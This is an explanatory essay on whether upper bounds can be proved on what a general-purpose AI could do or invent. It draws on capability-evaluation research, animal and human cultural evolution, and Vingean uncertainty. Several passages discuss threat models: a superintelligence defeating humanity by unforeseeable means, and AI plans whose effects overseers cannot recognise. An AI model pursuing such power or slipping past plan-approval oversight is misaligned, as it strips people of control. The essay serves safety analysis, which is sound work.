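# Can Upper Bounds Be Set on What a General-Purpose AI Could Do or Invent?

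## What an upper bound on a general-purpose AI would be

A general-purpose AI is an AI system that people can apply to many kinds of task, including tasks its makers did not list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts such systems with software built for one specialised function, and gives examples of what they can do, such as producing text, images, video and audio, and taking actions on a computer. Anyone who has to regulate, insure or defend against such a system would like to know the most it could do. An upper bound is a justified claim that a system cannot achieve more than a stated level.

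"Achieve" refers here to capability, meaning what a system can do with given tools, time and resources, whether or not it tries. A model that declines to write malicious software may still be able to write it.

### Why upper bounds are harder to prove than lower bounds

A lower bound is a level that a system has already reached and may exceed, so one success is enough to prove it. If an AI agent breaks into a test network once, it has shown that it can, even if it fails every time afterward. An upper bound must hold for every attempt, including those nobody has made yet.

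Let *A* be the set of strategies available to a system, including every prompt, tool, plan and amount of computing time that somebody could give it or that it could find for itself. Let *P(a)* be the performance that strategy *a* produces. The system's capability *C* is the largest value of *P(a)* over *A*. Trying one strategy *a₀* establishes a lower bound, *C* ≥ *P(a₀)*. To establish an upper bound, *C* ≤ *U*, someone has to show that *P(a)* ≤ *U* for every strategy in *A*, either by checking them all or by finding a rule, such as a theorem or a law of nature, that covers the unexamined ones.

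In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this to the testing of AI models. They accept that tests can establish lower bounds but argue that they cannot establish upper ones, because no principled method exists for telling whether the elicitation could have been better. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, since superseded, on a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws that let data spill past the memory a program has set aside for it. A project called Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, and it exploited 71% at the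 first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Taking the original 5% as an upper bound would have been wrong by a factor of twenty. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of capability claims in academic papers, generalises the point, arguing that a claim about a model that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration.

The asymmetry already affects what companies do. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The lack of an upper bound was enough reason to add the safeguards, without a demonstration that the models gave such help.

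A hundred failures by well-equipped testers are some evidence that an AI lacks an ability, even if they prove nothing, and most of science relies on this sort of evidence. Barnett and Thiergart themselves allow an exception where the worry is human misuse. In that case, testers only need to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities, so *A* shrinks to the strategies that attackers could find. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current testing meets even this standard, but the exception indicates that narrowing the claim might make a bound feasible.

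Lower bounds also need care, because a success proves a capability only at the task tested and under the conditions of the test, and the test's name may suggest a broader one. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that test questions leak into training data, and that any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Both problems can inflate scores. Scores can also understate ability when an agent with the necessary skill gets stuck on a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website.

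Their paper also uses "upper bound" to mean the best performance that an agent reaches under favourable conditions, a sense common among people who test AI. They had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, at a total cost of about $1,000 and with one avoidable human intervention. In this report's terms, that result is a lower bound, because it shows that the agent could do at least this much but not how much more it could have done.

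### From tic-tac-toe to a chess match in a real room

Some upper bounds are easy to prove. Tic-tac-toe has 765 distinct positions and 26,830 possible games, counting rotations and reflections as the same. A computer can check all of them, which shows that two perfect players always draw. A task's ceiling is the best performance that any agent, however intelligent, could achieve on it. Against a perfect opponent, the ceiling in tic-tac-toe is a draw. Children reach it once they learn to block and to watch for forks, so the headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, is zero. Because the proof depends only on the rules of the game, we can be certain that no future AI will do better without knowing anything about how that AI works.

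Performance at chess, taken as a formal game, also has an upper bound. The rules fix the legal moves and bring every game to an end, so each position must be a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to find out which, by following every line of play to its end and then working backwards. He also estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ lines to compare, which makes the procedure infeasible, and nobody has proved whether White can force a win from the opening position. A few bounds do follow directly from the rules, such as that no player can deliver checkmate on the first move.

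Computers have fully solved chess endings with seven or fewer pieces. In the longest of these, one side can force checkmate but needs 549 moves to do it (ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move). No human could find the way, and chess programs also make mistakes unless they can look up the answer. The limit on how well anyone can play these endings is therefore known exactly, and it is well above human play. The whole game also has such a limit, but we don't know where it is.

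Suppose instead that two people play at a table, with a referee and cameras, and a player's goal is to have the referee declare them the winner. The player can still look for good moves, but can also make a poor move that is likely to confuse this particular opponent, hum, offer the opponent money, drug their coffee, or shift a bishop while they look away. The player might also be able to bribe the referee, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Nobody can complete this list, because it depends on psychology, chemistry, electronics and the layout of the hall. The rules of chess forbid most of these acts but don't make them impossible, and an upper bound can rule out only what is impossible.

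A chess match of this kind is a rich domain, meaning that it has too many possible strategies for us to search and no known rules that exclude the outcome in question. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Formal chess has too many strategies to search, but it only partly meets the second condition. Its rules exclude a checkmate on move one, but we can't tell from them whether Black can always hold a draw. The match in the hall meets both conditions. Tic-tac-toe in the same hall would too, because the theorem about perfect play covers only the marks on the paper, not other things in the hall such as the coffee.

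A domain can be rich without having a high ceiling. Richness is relative to whoever does the searching (tic-tac-toe is rich for a small child), and it describes the ignorance of the person who wants to set the bound. The unlisted ways of winning a real chess match, for example, might add almost nothing to a competent human cheat's chances. In a rich domain, one particular way of proving an upper bound fails, which leaves open how much headroom there is. Some writers on AI safety think that nearly all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all we know, because so many things in the physical world affect one another. That is a reason to distrust short lists of what an AI might do, but a much weaker reason to believe that an AI could do anything in particular.

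### Narrow and general-purpose systems

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes a software system's scope (the domains in which it operates), its behaviour (the sorts of thing it does) and its results (its actual outputs). No human can predict the results of a top chess program, since anyone who could would be able to beat it. Its scope and behaviour are predictable, because it only plays chess. Narrow AI in general is like this, so its owner can set a useful upper bound on it with little effort. For example, someone who understands none of a chess program's moves can still be confident that it will not design a virus.

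Aguirre argues that the scope, behaviour and results of general-purpose AI can all be unpredictable. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, but it also acquired abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. This happened because text records people doing many different tasks, and a system that predicts such text well has to learn something about those tasks. An AI's outputs also contain an element of chance, and predicting a better player's moves would require that player's skill. This need for equal skill is part of what the literature calls Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer cannot predict a smarter agent's actions but can still predict that it will reach its goal.

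In the notation above, the set *A* for a chess program consists of legal chess moves. For a general-purpose system, nobody can say where *A* stops, though it may still have a limit. Aguirre, whose essay argues against building superhuman general-purpose AI at all, grants that engineers could in principle build systems with guaranteed limits on their behaviour, but he objects that present training methods do not produce them. Restricting a system's tools and access also removes strategies, though how many depends on what the system can do with the tools and access it still has.

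### Invention, and what counts as superhuman

Technology generation is the invention of new tools, methods or materials that widen what the inventor can do next. Someone who builds a better microscope can see previously invisible things, and may use what they see to build something else. If an AI can do this, its capability depends on time, so the set of strategies becomes *A(t)*. A test run in March measures what the system could do with the tools it had then. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that AI systems able to learn new capabilities on their own would no longer have a fixed capability profile. An upper bound on such a system needs a date or a list of permitted tools, and preferably both.

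This alone does not show that capability grows without limit. If the system keeps all its old tools, *C(t)* never falls, but it can still level off, and it can never exceed the task's ceiling. For example, no invention improves anyone's results at tic-tac-toe on paper. Whether and where invention in general levels off is a factual question that the definition does not settle.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Programs that are superhuman in a single field, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not qualify. The paper also addresses a difficulty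 with any definition that measures AI against humans, which is that people invent technology that lets them do more, so the standard keeps moving. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then having it do the task.

To block this, they fix the date of the technology. An ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of experts who work together on one problem for ten years using 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This standard sets a very high lower bound on what an ASI can do, but it doesn't indicate the most it could do.

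Definitions of AGI and superintelligence vary. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top human experts in essentially all cognitive tasks, which is closer to what Genewein and colleagues call ASI than to what they call AGI. Many writers use "superintelligence" more loosely, for any general AI that far exceeds individual humans at nearly all tasks.

### Three questions and four answers

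People who argue about upper bounds are often answering different questions. With a cure for ageing, for example, one question is whether any possible AI could ever find one, which depends on biology and the laws of physics. Another is whether AI could find one by 2040, which also depends on the length of clinical trials, the supply of computer chips and the speed of AI research. A third is whether a particular system can find one now, with the laboratory and budget it has.

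A bound on every possible AI would also apply to today's systems and those of 2040, but showing that today's system fails at a task does not show that a 2040 system would. Similarly, showing that physics permits a cure does not show when an AI will find one. Genewein and colleagues also distinguish how intelligent machines can become in principle from how quickly they will get there, and they think that nobody can reliably forecast either at present. They list physical and logical limits that no superintelligence could escape, but concede that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

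Four positions on upper bounds have formed around these questions:

- Some hold that nobody can set a useful bound, because the world is a rich domain and an inventive system keeps adding to its own means. This is mainly a view about what any possible AI could ever do.
- Others answer the same question by pointing to physics, computation and logic, which limit every machine regardless of its design.
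- A position with more interest in dates holds that experiments and institutions set the practical limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a long causal chain between increases in AI capability and effects on society.
- Those who test AI models try to bound one system at a time, and so address what a particular system can do now.

The testers' position appears to conflict with Barnett and Thiergart's claim that testing cannot yield upper bounds. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound, a number that particular models will not exceed on some measure of risk in a particular deployment setting. Much of the disagreement arises because this definition covers only particular models and settings. Each restriction on the model, the measure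 or the setting removes strategies from *A*, which makes the bound easier to defend but reduces what it covers.

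## Animal predators, toolmakers and the argument that invention has no visible limit

The belief that nobody can usefully bound an inventive AI owes much to a comparison between humans and other animals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this comparison in *The Power of Intelligence*, a short essay that begins five million years ago. The ancestors of lions and wolves hunted with teeth and claws, and their prey had evolved shells, horns, venom and camouflage. As some species evolved armour or poison, others evolved to crack the armour or tolerate the poison. Each species kept to its own niche, and nothing suggested that an ultimate weapon or an ultimate defence was possible.

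Humans then appeared, without armour, claws or venom. Their fingers were too weak to break a tree, their bodies could neither secrete steel nor get hot enough to melt metal, and there were no steel blades lying around. Their descendants built aircraft and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky imagines an observer of the early humans who finds it absurd that they might work metal, let alone alter DNA, and who expects them to need at least ten million more years of evolution before they can fly across continents.

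Yudkowsky does not number his steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. Natural selection gave animals weapons and defences, each advance met a counter, and no species won.
2. An observer who judged what was possible from that record, and from the animals' bodies, would have ruled out nearly everything that humans later did.
3. Humans did it anyway, by making tools and then using those tools to make others.
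4. The ability behind this was intelligence, which Yudkowsky describes as a power to search through chains of cause and effect for a route to a goal.
5. A sufficiently advanced AI would have the same ability, perhaps to a greater degree.
6. So the means that an AI has today do not bound what it could do later.

Yudkowsky is answering people who doubt that an AI could do much without a robot body, or who ask where it would get money. He replies that early humans had no money either and had to invent it. To answer these doubts, he only has to show that the means an agent has now are a poor guide to the means it will have later. He does not have to prove that a toolmaker's progress never stops, and he offers no proof of that.

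### Why tools change what an observer can infer

A wolf's jaws, legs and senses determine most of what it can do, and learning adds a modest set of skills. Both change mainly over generations, so a biologist who has watched enough wolves can say how fast a wolf runs and how large an animal a pack can bring down, and can expect the answers to hold next year.

In The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, anthropologist Eli Elster explains what is different about a toolmaker. Chimpanzees that smash nuts with rocks could learn which rocks work best by trying different ones and watching one another, but they would eventually reach the most force and precision possible with a rock held in the fist. Tying the rock to a stick would take them past that limit, because a handle adds leverage. As far as anyone knows, chimpanzees cannot see the benefit of doing this. People saw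 it and made hammers, then found that leverage also helps with throwing and cutting.

Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, draws the same distinction in general terms. A group can optimise techniques that rely on natural phenomena it already exploits, or it can start to exploit new ones. Derex defines a natural phenomenon as a feature of the environment that reliably produces a usable effect through the laws of physics, chemistry or biology. He argues that human culture is open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new and useful things with no known stopping point, because groups start to exploit new phenomena.

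Let *F* be the set of phenomena that a group exploits, and let *M(F)* be the best performance possible with those phenomena alone. Optimising can move the group towards *M(F)* but not past it. An observer who knows *F* can offer *M(F)* as an upper bound, as the biologist in effect does for wolves. If the group learns to exploit something new, *F* grows to *F′*, and *M(F′)* may be much higher than *M(F)*. The observer's bound then no longer applies to the group, although it was correct for the old phenomena. A discovery made for one purpose can also break a bound on an unrelated task, as leverage did for throwing.

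People sometimes say that the means available to animals change over generations while those available to humans grow within a lifetime, but this is truer of people today than of most of our past. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and the psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, places the move from Stone Age to Space Age technology within the last ten thousand years. For most of the time before that, someone who watched a human band for a lifetime would have seen much the same stone tools throughout. They could reasonably have concluded that humans were another animal with a fixed repertoire, and that bound would have held for thousands of generations before it failed.

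### Whether animal cultures also keep growing

Biologists have tested and revised the claim that only humans build on their own inventions. For decades, many of them explained human success by cumulative culture, in which people pass on an improvement and later learners add their own. Elster describes a study from the early 2000s in which Michael Tomasello's team gave cognitive tests to 105 human children, 106 adult chimpanzees and 32 adult orangutans. The children did better only at social learning, and Tomasello concluded that humans have a special kind of intelligence, suited to learning from others, rather than being smarter in general. This counts against an argument that credits human success to general intelligence, although the study compared children with adult apes and so may understate the gap between adults.

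Researchers have since found social learning, and some accumulation, in other species. Homing pigeons learn routes from one another and make small improvements that add up to efficient flight paths. Hooved mammals adjust their migrations over generations to follow plant growth. In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), the anthropologist Thomas Morgan adds the example of leafcutter ants. A new queen starts her colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and after millions of years of this, the fungus in the nests differs genetically from its wild relatives. He also cites evidence that chimpanzees have used tools for thousands of years, and perhaps millions.

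Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compare human culture with animal cultures and with two biological forms of inheritance outside the DNA sequence: epigenetic inheritance, which passes on changes in how genes work, and parental effects, in which a parent's condition or behaviour shapes its offspring. They conclude that neither cumulative change nor accurate transmission is unique to humans. They then evaluate seven other possible explanations for human dominance, such as whether new variants arise at random and whether individuals can pass on what they have acquired. They single out the open-ended range of variation possible in human culture. Morgan says the animal systems also accumulate changes, but run into constraints and stop developing.

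He suspects that the constraint is cognitive. Making porridge for children involves fetching the pots, adding ingredients in the right order, stirring until the consistency is right, and serving. Each of these is a goal with smaller steps inside it. Animals may be unable to imagine long sequences or subgoals, which would limit what their cultures can contain. This part of the proposal is a hypothesis. Researchers can compare cases to see which explanation fits best without measuring how open-ended any species is, which Elster says they have not yet worked out how to do.

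Some researchers doubt that animals have cumulative culture. *The transition from animal to human culture*, a 2023 simulation study, says that animal traditions spread and persist but generally do not improve or become more complex. A review by Dean and colleagues, discussed in *Complexity and technological evolution*, found the evidence for chimpanzees, capuchins, macaques and crows inconclusive. Morgan offers humpback whale song as an example of growing complexity, but Elster says that its complexity rises and falls over generations. Stewart-Williams says that the height of chimpanzee culture is the same as it was ten thousand years ago, using twigs to extract termites from their mounds.

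The toolmaker argument can hold under either result, because both camps agree that animal traditions stall and human ones have not. But Morgan and Feldman's distinction makes the argument harder to apply to AI. If animal traditions can accumulate improvements without being open-ended, the same could be true of machines. An AI that improves every month at a fixed set of tasks may be doing what the chimpanzees do with their rocks, so steady improvement alone would not show that it has no upper bound.

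### How human hunters compare with other predators

If toolmaking broke the stalemate between predators and prey, human hunters should far outdo other predators. Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015), in *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, gathered 2,125 estimates of the share of a prey population that a predator takes in a year. They compared hunters and fishers with wild predators that compete for the same land mammals and marine fish. Humans killed adult prey at median rates up to 14 times those of the wild predators.

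The margin depends on the prey. According to Smithsonian Magazine, marine predators take about 1% of adult biomass a year, while humans take a median of 14%, and 80% or more in extreme cases. Hakai Magazine's *Humans Kill 14 Times More Adult Fish Than Wild Predators* reports that humans kill large land carnivores at 9.2 times the rate other predators do, and mesocarnivores, which eat mostly but not only meat, at 4.3 times the rate. Science News Explores' *Humans are ‘superpredators’* reports that people kill about 6% of adult grazing mammals each year, roughly the same share as wild carnivores kill.

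These rates are only lower bounds on what people could do. Hunters with rifles could kill far more than 6% of the deer in many places if the law allowed it. Wildlife and fisheries managers also steer hunters and fishers towards adult animals, in theory to leave more food for the young. Policy therefore accounts for part of the difference.

The range of prey is perhaps more telling than the rate, and it shows that Yudkowsky's private niches no longer keep humans out. Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity’s diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, analysed records for 46,755 vertebrate species and found that humans use 14,663 of them, or 31%, for food, pets, medicine and other purposes. They then compared humans with 19 other predators within the area where each predator lives. Humans exploited about 5 to 300 times as many species, or 4 to 122 times as many if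 only food counts, and they used every vertebrate species that the jaguar preys on.

Darimont and colleagues attribute this to technology that lets people reach new prey and overcome its defences, or even exploit them. Many fish swim in schools, which protects them from natural predators but makes it easy for a trawler to net them all at once. Prey still counter human predators in some ways. Hunting and fishing can cause prey to evolve rapidly, and animals also learn to keep away. *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators* (Geng, Mammides and colleagues, 2026), a camera-trap study in southwestern China, found that prey avoided a site for up to 2.6 times longer after a hunter's visit than after a wild apex predator's.

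Geng and colleagues also found that human hunters, the most lethal predators, do not have all the effects that other predators have. Among sites matched by environment, those with dholes, golden cats or clouded leopards had 33% more species than those with hunters. The study had only 21 hunter sites, and hunting there is illegal and largely recreational. Nobody was trying to keep the forest diverse, so the result doesn't show whether people could do so if they tried.

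### The objection that populations did it

The 2023 study separately analyzed about 800,000 kill records from present-day subsistence peoples and identified only 504 vertebrate prey species, around 3% of the number that humans exploit worldwide. The two counts use different data, and subsistence hunters prefer large animals, so the gap does not measure ability alone. But these hunters have the same kind of brain as a trawler's crew, which suggests that some of the gap reflects access to trawlers and markets rather than individual brains. In a University of Victoria statement on the 2015 survey, Darimont attributed the scale of human predation to killing technology, global economic systems and short-sighted resource management.

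Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture and genes evolve together, has built a general account on observations like this. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he argues that the human capacity for culture is a specialised product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence. He also holds that cultural and genetic evolution have been entwined for more than a million years, and that the most successful societies are those that best capture and pass on what they inherit. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* recounts an example that Henrich and Richard McElreath use, Robert Burke's expedition of 1860. Neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the surroundings helped Burke's party to cross the Australian desert. The explorers were intelligent but lacked the local knowledge of Aboriginal people, who had lived in Australia for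 tens of thousands of years.

Laboratory work supports part of this account. Experimenters have had chains of participants copy and modify paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets, to see whether the products improve from one "generation" to the next. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 review, reports that improvement is more likely with teaching or language, and in larger or partly connected groups. Products can also improve when nobody understands why a design works, provided people copy the successful ones. This counts against the picture of a mind that reaches a goal by reasoning about causes.

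François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, used similar considerations to argue against runaway AI progress in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes in his rebuttal, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, mathematics, institutions and tools. He says that a gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and little to learn from, and that exceptionally intelligent people today do not gain exceptional power over their circumstances. Billions of brains working over millennia may produce an AI more intelligent than one person, but Chollet sees no more reason to expect that AI to build its own successor than to expect one of us to do so. If he is right, a lone clever machine is more like Burke than like humanity, and step 4 of the argument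 credits single minds with what populations did.

Living in groups and having plenty of time are not enough to explain human invention. Chimpanzees live in groups, learn from one another and have had tools for at least thousands of years, yet they still have no hammers. Something about human minds must be part of the explanation, whether it is Morgan's nested subgoals or a talent for learning from others. Intelligence alone isn't enough either. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. He also thinks that an uneducated human alone would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He calls the comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggestive but far from airtight, which seems fair.

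### What an AI would inherit

Yudkowsky's rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), accepts that human knowledge accumulated in populations but denies that an AI would have to repeat the process. His main example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. People developed the art of Go over many generations, and no human, however talented, could reinvent it alone and beat the masters. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and reached a far superhuman level after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky adds that increasing the number of people helps less than Chollet supposes. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum and were led by four chess masters.

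Both examples come from games, which limits what they can prove. A computer can hold the complete rules of Go and play as many games as its processors allow, so AlphaGo Zero could generate its own experience faster than is possible in chemistry or medicine. Kasparov had absorbed the accumulated chess knowledge of many other people before he played. Yudkowsky sees no sharp difference between learning Go and learning to reason or do science, but he grants that someone might argue for one and that no theorem he knows of settles the question.

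A stronger reply is that AI systems don't start from nothing. Developers train them on a large share of what people have written down, so the knowledge that Chollet locates in books and computers is available to them from the start. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. Most are directly relevant to how a culture stores knowledge and passes it on.

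| Advantage | What a digital system can do | What holds people back |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Take in several books within seconds | The pace of reading and speech |
| Internal processing speed | Run a line of thought faster, or many lines at once | Neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second |
| Working memory and memorisation | Memorise large parts of the internet | A brain that has to fit inside a skull |
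| Substrate independence | Move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | A mind tied to one body |
| Lossless replication | Start a new copy with everything the original has learned | Children who have to learn from the beginning |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Pool records of experience, and among similar copies even the learning signal itself | Teaching, which compresses and loses information |

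From this, Genewein and colleagues infer that the cultural evolution of superintelligent systems would plausibly become much faster than ours. This considerably weakens the accumulated-culture objection. Chollet argues against a single, isolated mind, which is not what developers are building. If populations and shared knowledge made humans powerful, a system that can become a population within hours, and whose members share nearly everything, has the ingredients he says such a mind lacks.

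The reply also has gaps. Copying and sharing spread knowledge but do not create it, and a million identical copies may all overlook the same idea. Partly connected groups can do well in experiments, which hints that complete sharing could reduce variety, although the participants were people. Genewein and colleagues note that watching a recording of someone else's actions can be insufficient for learning how to make decisions oneself. They also cite Neil Lawrence's argument that slow communication forces humans to form deep, abstract models of the world, which machines with fast connections may never need to develop. The written record is also incomplete. Burke's party needed know-how that people in the region practised but had not put in books, and some laboratory and workshop skill is probably unwritten too.

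### Limits that human invention has met

The history of one toolmaking species is enough to refute the rule that a creature's present means always limit its future achievements. If the rule were true, humans would still be on the savanna. The disputes over culture do not affect this argument, because the rule fails whether brains or populations made the later achievements possible.

It is much weaker evidence about what any particular AI will do. Social learning has arisen in many lineages, including ants, pigeons, whales and apes, but as far as we know it became open-ended in only one surviving lineage. Based on these frequencies, we would expect a new toolmaker to stall. AI systems already differ from the stalled lineages in some respects, since they work through nested subgoals and have produced new mathematical results. To learn how far their inventions widen what they can do next, we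 would have to examine their own record rather than that of chimpanzees.

Human progress has also slowed in places. Each generation has to learn what earlier ones knew before it can add anything, and *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, a 2011 modelling study, treats the growing effort this takes as a constraint on how far culture can accumulate. Chollet observes that scientific training is getting longer and specialities narrower, and claims that scientific progress is roughly linear despite the extra effort. Yudkowsky cites the growth of the world economy to argue that progress over the past ten thousand years has not been linear, but he broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science. He blames human bureaucracies for the slowdown and expects a single unified agent to avoid it, but gives little support for either claim.

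He also concedes that we may be running out of new physics to discover. In Derex's terms, the supply of usable phenomena could be finite, and then *M(F)* would stop rising for everyone, however intelligent. Yudkowsky answers that present technology is probably far below what known physics and biochemistry permit.

A limit that humans have met applies to an AI only if its cause lies in the world and not in us. For example, a person needs years to become a chemist, but an AI that its operators can copy may avoid that delay, while the speed of light constrains both. For most things that people have tried and failed to do, we don't know which kind of cause is responsible, and Elster lists whether human open-endedness has any true limits as an unanswered question.

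## Why the inventions of a smarter agent may be impossible to foresee

To set a useful bound on what an inventive AI could do, an observer seems to need some idea of what it might invent, and an observer less capable than the AI may be unable to form one. This is another argument for the view that nobody can set such a bound, and it would hold even if the comparison with animals failed.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem in his own work. He thought a story about the first human with amplified intelligence would be important, but he never wrote it. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied that no one could write that story. The AI alignment wiki entry *Vingean uncertainty*, on Arbital, is named after Vinge but rejects the conclusion that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own.

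### Predicting Deep Blue's moves

Arbital's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. The argument that predicting a better player takes equal skill has five steps:

1. Suppose you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. You could then sit down at a board and play that move yourself.
3. You would therefore play chess as well as Deep Blue.
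4. You do not play chess as well as Deep Blue.
5. So you cannot predict its every move.

Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves because it played chess better than they did.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is fairly narrow. It applies only to predictions you make with your own abilities, because anyone with a second copy of the machine could run it and see the move. Some moves are also predictable without a copy. If Deep Blue can take a queen for nothing, a beginner will usually guess that it will. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gives examples of safe predictions. According to Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, one example is that someone in 1975 could have known that future chess programs would not throw away their queens.

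An agent can also be unpredictable without being smarter than the observer. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a program that searches possibilities that people handle badly. Such a program may surprise people while being less competent overall, and most anecdotes about algorithms that do surprising things fit this description. A surprising result is therefore weak evidence of high capability.

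### Why the winner can be easier to predict than the moves

You can predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves. Arbital uses a thought experiment to show the difference. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and you give each a probability of 5%. Those probabilities are well calibrated, though not very informative. Imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that chooses each move at random using the probabilities you gave for Deep Blue. In any position, you have the same expectations about either player's next move, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

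You would also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which player made it. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than the best move you saw, and you should expect to do worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the move is probably just a bad one, and you should expect to win sooner. You draw different conclusions because you know that only Deep Blue searches for winning positions. With unlimited computing power, you could work out how the game would end from the moves alone, but since you can't, you have to rely on what you know about the players.

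The term "Vingean uncertainty" describes this position. Sometimes we can predict things about a smarter agent without knowing its goal. For example, if we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried power efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, replying to Vinge, was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

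These are mostly predictions of success, so they give a lower bound on what an agent will achieve, but no upper bound. In chess, the rules set an upper bound, because no result is better than a win. An AI whose task is to make money or cure diseases has no such best possible result.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the chess argument to a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think we can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human, though we don't know which moves it will play. They are similarly confident that a superintelligence would defeat us, though they cannot say how. They call predicting the outcome an "easy call" and predicting the method a "hard call". Their other easy calls include predicting that a lottery ticket will not win and that an ice cube will melt in hot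 water, although nobody can trace its molecules.

We have good independent evidence for those easy predictions. We know the odds of the lottery, physicists can explain why nearly all paths of the molecules end in melted ice, and Stockfish has a long record of wins. No superintelligence has a record of conflicts with humanity, so the prediction that one would win has to rest mainly on what "superintelligence" means. A system that far exceeds us at nearly everything would presumably exceed us at conflict too. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large an advantage a system would need, or whether anyone will build a system with that advantage.

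Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, complains that vagueness about the method makes the argument look weak, because people usually want specifics before they believe something. Quirk points out that many routes could lead to the same outcome and only one has to work, so refuting one scenario does not refute the general claim. This is correct, since it is at least as likely that some route works as that a particular one does. But the general claim could still be improbable, for instance if every route needs the same infeasible step. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that an AI will invent new options for itself as it grows smarter. That takes creativity, which Quirk thinks the book has not shown AI will have.

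### Strategies we could not list or would not recognise

An agent is cognitively uncontainable for an observer who cannot think of all the strategies it might use, which in the earlier notation means the observer knows only part of the set *A*. Deep Blue is a mild case. After it moves, you can see exactly what changed on the board, and with enough time you could work out why the move was good. You know all the rules and lack only the capacity to calculate their consequences.

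Strong cognitive uncontainability is more serious. The agent knows facts that the observer doesn't, and can use them to form strategies that the observer would not recognise as workable even if shown them beforehand. Suppose someone in the tenth century wants to cool a house. They understand the problem and may have good ideas, such as building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the living room, but they will not think of an air conditioner. Even if they found an exact blueprint for one, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. Thinking for longer would not help them much, because they would need experiments or somebody to explain the physics.

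The difference matters to anyone who hopes to supervise an AI by approving its plans. If the only problem is that we cannot list its strategies in advance, we can still have it submit each plan and reject the dangerous ones. If the AI is strongly uncontainable, we may read a plan carefully and still not know what the plan would do.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects arguments for and against the view that a smarter agent's inventions may be impossible to foresee. One argument in favour is that some domains, such as human psychology, are rich and poorly understood, and have surprised us before. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, although both had the same kind of brain, and we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of nature. On the other side, we understand some domains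 well enough to rule some things out. For example, no agent, however smart, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The apparent absence of aliens is also weak evidence against some hidden possibilities, such as faster-than-light travel, since aliens might already have used it to get here.

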